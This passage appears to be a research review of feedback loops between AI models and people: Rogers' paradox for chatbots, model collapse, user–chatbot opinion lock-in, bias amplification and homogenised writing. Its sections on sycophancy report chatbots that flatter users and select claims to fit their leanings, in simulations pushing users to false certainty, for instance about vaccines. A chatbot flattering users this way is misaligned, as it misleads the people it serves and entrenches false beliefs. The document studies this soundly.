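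But learners do no better than before, since they still do all the work of learning and get the same result. If copiers do only as well as learners, the population is as well off as it would be if nobody could copy. This is Rogers' paradox, in which copying spreads because it benefits each person who takes it up, but eventually benefits nobody.

Le applies this to AI models. The experiments on successive language models had a fixed supply of fresh data, whereas here the supply depends on whether people find it worthwhile to learn. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Learners are always right but pay a cost $c$, so they end up with $1-c$. Askers pay nothing and are right with probability $a$, the model's accuracy. If $a$ is higher than $1-c$, more people ask, the next model learns from more copied text, and its accuracy falls. If $a$ is lower, people go back to learning, and accuracy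 recovers. The two groups do equally well when

$$a^* = 1-c.$$

In the long run, the model becomes just reliable enough for people to keep using it. A larger model or dataset doesn't change this, because the model's accuracy depends only on how hard it is for people to find the answers themselves.

### How many people must keep learning

To find out how much fresh text this takes, suppose that each fact changes with probability $u$ between one model and the next. A share $f$ of the training text comes from people who found out for themselves, and the rest is an exact copy of what the previous model stated. Then

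$$a_{t+1} = (1-u)\,[\,f + (1-f)\,a_t\,].$$

When accuracy has settled, $a_{t+1}$ and $a_t$ are both $1-c$. Putting this in gives

$$1-c = (1-u)\,(1-c+cf), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f^* = \frac{u\,(1-c)}{c\,(1-u)}.$$

If $c = 0.3$ and $u = 0.05$, finding out uses up 30% of what the answer is worth, and one fact in 20 changes per generation. The model then settles at 70% accuracy, and the fresh share is $0.035/0.285$, or about 12%.

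More than 12% of people have to be learners, though, because models also write some of the text directly. If models write a share $s$ of the text and a share $h$ of people are learners, the fresh share is $f = (1-s)h$. With $s$ at 30%, a fresh share of 12.3% requires $h$ to be $0.123/0.7$, or about 17.5%. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of web pages contain AI text, so 30% is not an extreme assumption.

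The other 82.5% of people ask the model and write down its answer. In Le's simulation, people did better than before when the model first appeared, because most text still came from learners. The advantage disappeared as copies accumulated, and the average payoff returned to 0.7.

The model is more accurate when learning takes less effort. If the effort of finding out is 0.1, accuracy settles at 90%, because people go back to learning as soon as the model is wrong more than one time in ten. This requires 47% of the text to be fresh. If the effort is 0.6, people accept a model that is right 40% of the time, and less than 4% of the text is fresh.

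Imperfect copying raises the amount of learning needed. If the model loses one copied fact in ten, the fresh share in the main example rises from 12% to 29%. If the model copies perfectly but always gives the majority answer in its training text, the share rises from 12% to 32%, because the model keeps giving the old answer until the new one is in the majority.

Stack Overflow also points to a gap in Le's model, which assumes that learners and askers are equally likely to write about what they know. A programmer who solves a new problem and tells nobody learns something but adds no fresh data. If all the askers wrote but only half of the learners did, about 30% of people would have to be learners instead of 17.5%.

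### Unequal costs and cheap checking

The strict paradox depends on learning taking everyone the same effort. Le also considers effort spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, with the average still 0.3. With 30% model-written text, accuracy settles at 81%, so people who can learn with less than 0.19 effort do so, and the rest ask. The average payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the model. The gains go to those who would find learning hardest. Someone who needs 0.5 effort to learn used to end up with a payoff of 0.5 and now gets 0.81, while an expert who needs 0.1 gets 0.9 either way.

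This fits the common experience that chatbots help people outside their own field. But the model's accuracy still depends on people near the dividing line, and it falls as models write more of the text, reaching 76% when they write 60% of it.

Checking offers another way out. Suppose people can ask the model, test the answer at a cost $c_v$, and find out for themselves only if it is wrong. Their payoff is

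$$1 - c_v - (1-a)\,c.$$

With $c = 0.3$, $c_v = 0.05$ and a model that is 70% accurate, this comes to 0.86, well above the 0.70 that learners and askers get. So checking spreads. Everything the checkers write is correct, which makes the model more accurate and checking less necessary. Checkers and askers do equally well when

$$a^{**} = 1-\frac{c_v}{1-c},$$

which is 93% in this example. The balance is stable, because the model gets worse if some people stop checking, and checking then pays again. It works only if checking costs less than $c(1-c)$, or 0.21 here.

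By Le's equations, when models write 30% of the text, about 98% of people must check answers to keep the model at 93%. Without any model-written text, 68% would be enough. Real checks can also be wrong, especially if the page a user consults was copied from a model.

Le tested these results only in simulations built on the same assumptions, not on real users or trained models. A field experiment could give some users of a chatbot a quick way to test its answers, then compare what they publish with what other users do. Programming would be a good place to start, since running code often takes seconds.

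### The same choice in other models

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour had a 1% chance of changing at each step. People could learn alone, which carried a small penalty and had a 66% chance of success, or copy an AI that adopted the population's average behaviour at every step. Using the AI carried no penalty, but the population ended up knowing no more than when everyone learned alone.

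A rule that stopped people from consulting the AI whenever they would probably do better learning alone didn't help the population either, although people used the AI much less. Letting people look at the AI's answer and then learn for themselves if it was wrong did help. This supports Le's result on checking, but it isn't independent evidence because it tests the same idea in a similar model. Collins and colleagues also assume that people recognise every wrong answer, though they cite research suggesting that people often don't.

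In a further version of the model, each use of the AI made a person 10% worse at learning alone. The population's knowledge then settled at a lower level, even with checking. It stayed high if people could also learn from other people, which took more effort but didn't erode their skills. If real chatbots have this effect, a forum could be worth keeping even when getting the same answers from a chatbot takes less effort.

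In Rogers' model, a new way of copying leaves people no better off. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) shows how it can leave them worse off. In the paper's model, two people work on something together and share the result. Each can do the work, use AI, or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort than doing the work, but the AI's output gets worse as more people use it.

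In one case from the paper, a person's own work costs 2 and adds 2.25 to both partners' payoffs. Without AI, everyone works and each person gets $2.25 + 2.25 - 2$, or 2.5. Using AI costs 1.5, and when half the population uses it, an AI contribution is worth 1.75 to each partner. An AI user saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 in benefit, so nobody has a reason to switch. The user's partner also loses 0.5 but saves nothing. Since half of all partners use AI, each person's average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25.

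Baumann and colleagues prove that this always happens when people would do a task without AI and some still do it by hand after AI arrives. AI improves welfare for tasks that nobody would otherwise do. It can also help when the quality of its work declines only slightly with use, so that the saved effort outweighs the loss. But people who get used to AI for dull tasks may go on to use it where it does harm.

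The proof assumes that wider use makes AI worse. Developers who keep their old data can avoid much of that decline, as the work on accumulation showed. The model also assumes that AI never does better work than people, which is no longer true of many programming tasks. It therefore describes a danger that would arise under certain conditions, and doesn't show that programmers are already worse off.

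*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) is about the range of what people know. A model tends to produce answers from the centre of a distribution. If these are easier to get than unusual answers, people may stop looking for the unusual ones, even if the model still contains them. The Decoder gives Peterson's example of someone who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". This answer isn't false, so it would be correct by Le's measure of accuracy, but it leaves out every other explanation.

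In Peterson's simulation, the truth is a bell-shaped curve with thick tails, and public knowledge is an estimate from the 100 most recent samples. About 1.3% of the curve lies more than three units from the centre. If all 100 samples are drawn from the whole curve, the chance that none lies that far out is 26%. If half come from a model that never produces samples that far out, the chance rises to 51%.

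Individuals in the simulation can still pay to explore when they expect to benefit, but the public also gains from what they find. When public knowledge draws only on recent samples, it is easily lost, much as information is lost when old training data is replaced. Libraries slow this loss, although an old book has little effect on current beliefs if nobody consults it.

### Other sources of new data

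Chatbots reduced the number of public posts, but nobody has shown that having fewer posts made later models worse. Models have become much better at programming while activity on Stack Overflow has declined. Old data may have been enough so far, or model developers may have found substitutes, since they can get new data from elsewhere.

People may also keep learning even when the personal benefit doesn't justify the effort. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe public knowledge as a by-product of learning. For example, a doctor who works through a difficult case helps one patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. AI advice can weaken the motive to do this work. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) replies that the worst outcome is unlikely if curiosity, professional norms or institutional duties keep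 people learning. Consistent with this, Le's equations imply that if 30% of people in the main example always found out for themselves, the model's accuracy would settle at 80% instead of 70%.

Private chats are the most obvious substitute for public questions. A programmer may paste in an error message, try the suggested fix and report whether it worked, which gives the chatbot's company data that Stack Overflow never had. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the company owns this data. The leading company could use it to improve its model while its rivals have less and less public data to train on. Kim and colleagues add that no community checks a private answer or keeps it in a searchable archive. Models could therefore keep improving while the public record deteriorates.

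Other public channels do not seem to be making up for this. *Coding Alone?* found that on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, people's output had become less closely linked to their participation in public reviews and discussions. Contacts between projects declined more moderately. The study does not establish whether programmers now exchange knowledge elsewhere.

Developers can also pay for data, which addresses the problem in Le's model directly by covering some of the learner's cost. OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow in 2024, but a deal with a site doesn't pay the volunteers who write the answers, and the number of questions fell by a further 73% the next year. Paying people to produce new data is more promising. Han and colleagues describe a company, Instawork, that connects businesses with people who wear cameras while cooking and cleaning to produce footage for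 training robots. Few people would have recorded and published such footage without pay.

Finally, AI systems can test things for themselves. When a function changes in a new version of a programming language, an AI agent can run the old code, see it fail and try something else, even if no one has written about the change. In simulations by Collins and colleagues, the population knew much more when an AI learned from the world easily and reliably, but less when the AI often drew the wrong conclusions and people didn't check its answers.

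Programming is unusually well suited to such tests because a computer can run thousands of them in an hour, and a failed test usually does no harm. Tests like these can't show whether a drug has a rare side effect or how a local office applies a new rule. Someone has to treat the patients or deal with the office, then write down what happened where others can find it.

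## Chatbots and users who take up each other's opinions

Many of the questions people ask chatbots can't be settled by experiment, such as whether a judge should have retired sooner or whether a shrinking population is a good thing. Developers have to rely on what people have written about them and on which answers users prefer. Users take some of their opinions from chatbots, and the next version of the model learns from what those users write and prefer. People carry the opinions from one version to the next, so the loop doesn't require AI-written web pages.

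Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that when chatbots and users take up each other's opinions, the result can be lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs dominates and new evidence no longer shifts it. The problem starts when each side treats the other as an independent source. Developers treat users' views as human judgement even though the model has already influenced those views, and users treat the model as a neutral third party even though it learned from people like them. One source is then counted as several, as happened when newspapers copied the coati's nickname from Wikipedia.

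### A threshold for trust

Qiu and colleagues imagine $N$ agents, one AI model and $N-1$ users who never talk to one another. All of them estimate the same number, and in each round each agent makes one new measurement with some random error. An agent's private estimate is the average of its own measurements. Its combined estimate also includes what it receives from other agents, and is the only estimate it passes on.

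Each estimate has a precision, the reciprocal of its variance, which expresses how confident the agent is. Under Bayes' rule, the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up. If $p$ lists the agents' private precisions and $q$ their combined ones, then

$$q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + W q_t.$$

Here $W$ is the trust matrix. With only two users, it is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

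The first row represents the AI model, which multiplies each user's claimed precision by a fraction $\lambda_1$. Each of the other rows represents a user, who multiplies the AI model's claimed precision by a fraction $\lambda_2$ and ignores the other user. Each further user adds another $\lambda_1$ to the first row and a new row that starts with $\lambda_2$ and is otherwise zero.

Suppose every user starts with one unit of precision. The AI model adds these up to $(N-1)\lambda_1$ units, and each user then adopts a fraction $\lambda_2$ of that. After two rounds, each unit has come back as $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ units. If this product is below 1, the returned precision shrinks over time and the combined estimates approach the truth. If it is above 1, the returned precision grows exponentially, while real evidence grows by only one measurement per agent per round. New measurements soon have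 almost no weight, and the group settles on a false value.

With 100 users, $N$ is 101 and the product is $100\lambda_1\lambda_2$, so trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. Confidence rises abruptly there. After 100 rounds, the 101 agents have made 10,100 measurements between them. Under the equation, with trust of 0.09 each way, a user is as confident as about 520 measurements would justify. With trust of 0.10 the figure is 2,800, and with trust of 0.11 it is about 830,000.

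The theorem behind this result has a misprint. It states that the private estimate, $\hat\mu$, misses the truth, but that estimate is an average of someone's own measurements, so it approaches the truth however much anybody trusts the AI model. The proof in the appendix deals with the combined estimate, $\hat\nu$, and the theorem makes sense if $\hat\nu$ replaces $\hat\mu$. The difference also matters in practice, because users in this model could always recover the truth by going back to their own measurements.

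### Slightly wrong and unable to learn

In this theorem, a "false" belief is any belief that isn't exactly right, even if it is very close. With trust of 0.11 each way, the equations give a final error of about 3% of the typical error in one measurement. The error is this small because the final belief depends mostly on the first twenty or so rounds, which contain about 2,000 independent measurements.

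The greater loss is that the group can no longer learn. All rounds after the 50th together get less than 1% of the weight. If the true value changed in round 51, the combined estimates would move less than 1% of the way towards the new one, however long evidence kept arriving. An early mistake that all users share, perhaps because they read the same article, would also become permanent, since averaging over 100 people doesn't remove it.

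### Who would have to discount

Qiu and colleagues assume that nobody allows for shared sources. If each user did so by subtracting their own contribution from the AI model's answer, the product in the 0.11 example would fall only from 1.21 to about 1.20. The growth comes mainly from the AI model, which adds up 100 reports that all contain its own previous answer. If the developer could remove those previous answers from the reports, confidence would not keep growing, even if users still counted their own opinions twice. The developer would need a record of what the chatbot had told each user, just as correcting clicks for exposure requires a record of what a recommender showed.

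The threshold also falls as the number of users rises. Taken literally, this means a chatbot with a billion users would need trust of only about 0.00003 in each direction. Qiu and colleagues warn against that reading, because people place less trust in each member of a large group. For example, a poll of five million strangers may move someone less than a talk with five friends.

There is some evidence that users discount what chatbots tell them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tended to agree with and flatter the user. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The gap between people with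 opposite leanings still narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed in advance had expected it to widen. Accuracy also improved on the questions that had right answers.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expected some flattery, allowed for it and kept the information. When the chatbot had instructions to flatter more, the gap narrowed less but still didn't widen. But flattery is much easier to allow for than a shared source, because users can see that a chatbot keeps agreeing but can't tell from its answers that earlier versions helped to form the opinions it was trained on.

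### A hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues tested the loop on opinions expressed in words by having the language model GPT-4.1-Nano simulate an authority and 100 people who consulted it. They took four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, had betrayed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and gave its view, and the simulated people updated theirs.

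The team scored opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. On Ginsburg, the average began near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9. On all four topics, the group ended near one of the extremes.

The instructions probably produced much of this result. They described the authority to the simulated people as an expert, limited the authority to opinions already in the group, and barred anyone updating an opinion from calling the issue complex. With these rules and no outside evidence, the variety of opinions was almost certain to fall, so the simulation illustrates the hypothesis but doesn't test it on people.

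### Value-laden topics in WildChat

The same team looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a one-year record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website. After removing 97,809 conversations that were probably automated, they used a language model to list the concepts in each user's messages and arranged the concepts in a tree, with related ones on neighbouring branches. Messages count as varied if two concepts picked at random from them usually share only a very broad branch. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

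Over the year, the variety of these value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The better evidence comes from the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three dates with enough data, but this result was less stable with other measures of variety. For the last GPT-3.5 update, the trend turned significantly downwards on only two of six measures, and it turned upwards on one (p = 0.06).

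A further test followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for language, date and other differences. On all six measures, each user's messages appeared to become less varied after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result on the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

Concepts are also an indirect measure of belief. People who ask about abortion mention much the same concepts whichever side they are on, so the data show a change in what people discussed, but not necessarily in what they thought. People might also use a new version for different tasks, and outsiders can't tell how much each version had learned from recent users.

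Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and recommend randomised experiments. A chatbot company could, for instance, train one version on all recent feedback and another only on feedback from people who hadn't used its earlier versions. It could then randomly assign users to the two versions and compare the two groups' opinions a few months later.

### Small biases that grow on the way round

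In the Bayesian model, the AI adds up other people's views without distorting them, but a real AI system can exaggerate them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

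Fifty new people then did the task, seeing the classifier's answer after giving their own on each trial. Before they saw any of its answers, they chose "more sad" about half the time. By the last block of trials, they had learned the classifier's bias and chose "more sad" 61% of the time, even though they still answered first.

The classifier exaggerated the bias in people's answers because those answers were noisy. Suppose that 53% of the labels are "sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which ones. A program trained to be right as often as possible should label every picture "sad", which raises the share from 53% to 100%. Glickman and Sharot got this result when they trained the classifier on random labels with a three-point bias. When the labels were otherwise accurate, the classifier's bias stayed at three points. A low temperature setting has a similar effect on language models.

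When people took the classifier's place, those who had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. Participants who then saw this second group's answers did not become more biased. Part of the difference came from whether participants believed the answers were from an AI or a person. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, but in only 11% of those with a person. When the team passed the classifier off as a person, participants still picked up its bias, though more slowly.

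Accuracy spreads through the loop as readily as bias. In another task, where people judged the movement of dots, those who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves. They also believed it had influenced them more than a biased algorithm had, although the two had influenced them equally.

Glickman and Sharot's experiment stopped after one turn of the loop. Nobody trained a second classifier on the last group's answers, so any further growth in the bias is an inference. The researchers also don't know how long the learned bias lasts, but it does extend to social judgements, at least briefly. The image generator Stable Diffusion made 85% of its "financial managers" white men. After looking at these pictures, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%.

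### Loops within one conversation

One user and one chatbot can also pass an opinion back and forth. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe and who reasons perfectly from what she hears. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot either reports a randomly chosen fact or, when sycophantic, makes whichever claim best supports what she just said. Each claim shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 towards one side, so she goes from 50% to 99% confidence once she has heard twelve more claims for one side than for the other.

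If the chatbot always flatters, half of the simulated users become 99% sure of the false belief within 100 rounds. A chatbot limited to true facts does less harm, but it can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention. Telling users about the flattery also reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because they still can't be certain which answers were flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the underlying error as circular updating. Examples that a chatbot picks to fit a user's hypothesis are not evidence of whether it is true, but she becomes more confident if she takes them for new evidence.

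In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and Anthis (2026) fitted statistical models to conversations about delusional beliefs and found that users and chatbots influenced each other. Users had a strong but short-lived effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. The largest effect over time was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

These private loops make people's opinions diverge. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who started with the same doubts became certain of opposite conclusions. The collective loop described by Qiu and colleagues makes opinions converge, so the net effect could be to make a population's opinions either more or less alike.

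Experiments haven't settled whether chatbots make their users' opinions more alike. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six leading models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. The spread of opinions on the proposals rose by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not significantly different from the control group (p = 0.07). In earlier deliberative polls, where people discussed the same proposals with one another, the spread fell by 0.13 points. The chats had no detectable effect on the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

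This is compatible with the narrowing that Conlon and Schwardmann observed, because they measured the distance between two groups with opposite leanings, which can shrink even as opinions within each group spread out. Mixed networks of people and AI may also end up less polarised. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites preliminary evidence of this from Gaubert and colleagues.

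### Ideas and essays that converge

Homogenisation is easier to demonstrate in writing and ideas than in opinions. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reviews several experiments with the same pattern. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. In the most extreme case, a brainstorming task asked people to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Meincke and colleagues found that 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine participants independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

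The effect depends on how people use the tool. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let a random 55 of them use a chatbot. About half of those 55 had it write much of the text. These heavy users' essays clustered tightly, and the share that took no side was 69% higher than in the control group. Those who used it lightly or not at all wrote essays as varied as the control group's. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people with weak opinions may have delegated more of the writing.

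A second test by Abdulhai's team avoids that problem. They gave 86 essays from 2021 to three models for editing and compared the results with the writers' own revisions. The writers made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly went in the same direction. The models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion even when told to correct only the grammar.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found in an experiment that a pool of metaphors became less varied when AI supplied the ideas but kept its variety when AI only polished people's ideas. Polishing may change a metaphor's meaning less than an argument's, since an editor can reverse an argument by changing a few words.

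Similar wording also doesn't necessarily mean similar thinking. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared programming contest entries from 2019 to mid-2026. The code's literal syntax had become more alike, but there was no evidence that contestants' approaches had. Sourati and colleagues likewise analysed 880,000 texts and found that style had become more uniform while the core content was unchanged (summarised in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, 2026).

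Most of these experiments collected work that people had produced separately. Results can differ when work passes from one participant to the next. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues, participants in a network repeatedly chose and rewrote one another's stories. Networks of people alone had the lowest average variety (0.82), and networks of AI alone had the highest (0.88). Mixed networks began about as low as the human ones, but their variety grew the most, and by the last rounds they were the most varied.

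Youngblood and colleagues explain this by how people and the AI treated the stories they received. People kept the characters and plot, while the AI dropped most of them in favor of something new, so a mixture of the two had both continuity and novelty. Adding fresh data to a line of models works in a similar way, although here people and the AI each supplied something the other lacked.

### One model for everyone

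A recommender gives each user a different feed, whereas developers mostly train a chatbot to suit all its users at once. If everyone moved a tenth of the way towards the same answer each time they consulted a chatbot, the spread of their opinions would shrink by 65% after ten consultations. If each person instead moved towards an answer that matched the view they already held, the spread would stay the same. A shared model can therefore make a whole population's opinions more alike, while a personalised feed can narrow what each person sees without reducing the differences between people.

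Users are unlikely to notice this second kind of narrowing. In one experiment that Youngblood and colleagues describe, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with another tool, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT.

People who take their answers from the same model also make the same mistakes. If 101 people each judge a question independently and are right 80% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong. If they all adopt the answer of a model that is right 95% of the time, each person is right more often, but the majority is wrong 5% of the time.

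Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising the model would not solve the problem, because it would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their own formula is more encouraging. With one user and one model, $N-1$ is 1, so lock-in requires $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ to be greater than 1, which means that at least one side must give the other's evidence more than full weight. But people may well trust a personal assistant more than a general one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which users come to trust and rely more on an assistant that fits them closely, while it keeps steering them towards preferences it learned in the past.

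Consulting several companies' chatbots helps only if their answers differ. The six models in the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues did not differ significantly overall in their effects on people's opinions. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) cite several studies that found similar outputs across different model families. They also asked 29 models for solutions to climate change and compared versions from before and after post-training. They conclude that specialised models, such as one trained for questions about the climate, can help preserve a wider range of solutions.

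## What the cases share and where they differ

In all seven loops, loosely speaking, something goes out, comes back and gets worse. They are easier to tell apart by what each one copies, selects, takes in and loses. In the last column of the table, training a real model counts as an experiment, and using software to stand in for people or the web counts as simulation.

| Loop | What it copies | What selects | What comes in from outside | What it loses | Evidence outside simulation |
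|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on model output | Generated text | Chance, sampling settings, filters | Human text, old or new | Rare words and facts, later accuracy | Strong for small models, none for deployed ones |
| Recommender systems | Records of clicks | Ranking by predicted response | New items, independent choices | Evidence about unseen items, sometimes variety | Field experiments with mixed results |
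| Echo chambers | Opinions, including whom to trust | Trust in insiders, helped by some feeds | Outsiders' testimony | Correction by outsiders | Good on feeds, thin on distrust |
| Errors that become their own source | One false claim | The search for something to cite | Checks of that claim | Independence between sources | Strong for single cases, none on how often it happens |
| AI-written pages and chatbots | Chatbots' answers | Search rankings, a model's preference for its own answers | New human pages | Range of answers, human pages' places in results | Good for separate steps, none for the whole loop |
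| Question-and-answer sites | Answers in old posts | People's choice between asking a model and finding out | Problems that people solve and write up in public | New public answers | Strong for the fall in posts, none for harm to later models |
| Chatbots and their users | Opinions | Users' trust, training on what users write and prefer | Users' own experience | Range of opinions, ability to learn from new evidence | Experiments on one turn of the loop, weak beyond that |

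### Four processes behind seven loops

Model collapse happens mainly because sampling loses items. The same process affects chatbots that answer from a few search results and people who copy one another's opinions at random. In all three cases, rare items tend to disappear first, and the items that remain differ from one run to the next.

There is good evidence that retrained models and random copiers are more than superficially similar, because a small but steady outside influence works on both. For the models, that influence is real data, and for the copiers, it is stubborn voters. But both results are mathematical, and real people rarely copy at random. Nobody has tested whether a small supply of new human pages would work on the search loop.

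Copying can also do more damage than neutral drift alone. Le trained a small model that writes one letter at a time, and it misspelled most rare words in its first generation. After six generations, only 4% of the rare words remained.

Reinforcement of what is already popular also ends with fewer items, but this happens because the selection rule favours common items out of proportion to their share. A recommender that ranks by past clicks does this, and so do a filter that keeps likely text and a low temperature setting. More data slows sampling loss but doesn't stop reinforcement. Stopping it requires a different selection rule, such as one that weights clicks by exposure.

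People can double count evidence without losing any of it. When someone mistakes a copy for an independent source, their confidence grows even though they have no new evidence. This happens with the coati's nickname, the like-minded advisers in an epistemic bubble, the chatbot that flatters its user, and the loop between chatbots and the public. Something similar happens in ordinary pre-training, where a model can't distinguish a thousand copies of a sentence from a thousand separate reports. Developers delete duplicate pages for the same reason that readers check whether three newspapers relied on one source. Software can easily find identical wording, but both software and people have trouble detecting when differently worded reports share a source.

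A shrinking supply of fresh data is a separate problem from copying. On Stack Overflow, as in Rogers' paradox, people contribute less when copying takes less effort than finding things out themselves. This drop in contributions doesn't distort information by itself, but it leaves less new material to offset sampling loss, reinforcement and double counting.

The four processes don't fully explain some cases that resemble model collapse. Good videos disappear for lack of incentives, and a false nickname spreads through accurate copying. Echo chambers involve double counting among members, but none of the four processes explains the distrust that keeps them closed.

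### Where chains of learners end up

The strongest formal link between people and models comes from research on how languages evolve. In iterated learning, each learner studies examples the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) derives the long-run outcome of such chains.

Their learners start with a prior, which measures how readily they adopt each possible language before hearing any of it. It includes the effects of limited memory and general habits of learning as well as any inborn preference. A learner combines the prior $P(h)$ for each language $h$ with the data $d$ by Bayes' rule, then picks a language at random in proportion to the resulting probabilities. If the previous speaker's language follows the prior, the chance that the next learner picks $h$ is

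$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h).$$

A chain that has reached the prior stays there, and Griffiths and Kalish show that it gets there from almost any starting language. The first speaker's language affects the next few learners, but the prior influences every learner.

One of their examples has two tiny languages, A and B, each with a single word that speakers say when they see certain objects. The languages agree on half of all objects. Each learner watches the previous speaker react to one object, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. The prior gives A a probability of 60%.

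If the languages agree about the object, the learner finds out nothing and picks A with a probability of 60%. If the reaction fits only A, the probability rises to 97%, and if it fits only B, it falls to 7%. When the chain starts with a speaker of B, the first learner picks A 36% of the time, averaged over everything that speaker might do. The second learner picks A 50% of the time, the third 56% and the fifth 59%. When the chain starts with a speaker of A, the probability of picking A falls from 76% to 60%. In the long run, the starting language has no effect on which language learners pick.

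Now suppose that every learner picks whichever language is more likely. When an object gives no evidence either way, they always pick A, and in the long run 95% of learners speak A. The result is the same across a wide range of priors, including 51% and 90% for A, so picking the most likely answer can turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. Low temperature exaggerates a model's preferences in a similar way.

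The die is a limiting case, a learner that has no prior and matches its sample exactly. It eventually reaches what Griffiths and Kalish call a sink, a state the chain never leaves. If a chain has several sinks, where it starts affects which one it reaches. A learner whose prior gives every option some probability also forgets the original data, but it returns to what its prior favors instead of getting stuck. Le's restarted OPT-125m lineages are consistent with this, since Meta's weights probably kept supplying rare words.

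Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, tested models by checking whether the starting point affected where a chain ended. They told a model how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips. They then simulated ten flips of a coin biased to match the prediction, gave the model the result and repeated the process. GPT-4o-mini's chains ended at all heads or all tails, in proportions that depended on the start, as the die's would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains settled around half heads wherever they began.

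This test bears on an earlier study by Zhu and Griffiths (2024), *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They ran similar chains with GPT-4, and most ended near all heads or all tails. They interpreted this as GPT-4's prior, partly because people's chains look much the same. But a model that only repeats the proportion it has seen would produce the same pattern even if its prior didn't favor biased coins. On another of their tasks, predicting how long a man of a given age will live, all the models that Cui and Yu tested reached similar answers from every starting point, as the theory predicts for learners who sample. Neither team retrained a model, so these chains can't cause model collapse, though they can reveal a model's tendencies.

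### A chain of people and a chain of chatbots

In an experiment, 288 students in 32 chains of nine learned how the width of one bar determined the height of another. Each person's answers in a final test became the next person's lessons. The chains began with an upward-sloping straight line, a downward line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. In 28 of them, people ended up with an upward line regardless of the start. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites this result as support for convergence on the prior. Even random pairs became a neat line, so losing the original information can look like an improvement.

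The bias in each person can be weak. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which small artificial languages were passed from one learner to the next. Unpredictable variation disappeared along the chain, although individual learners had only a slight tendency to remove it.

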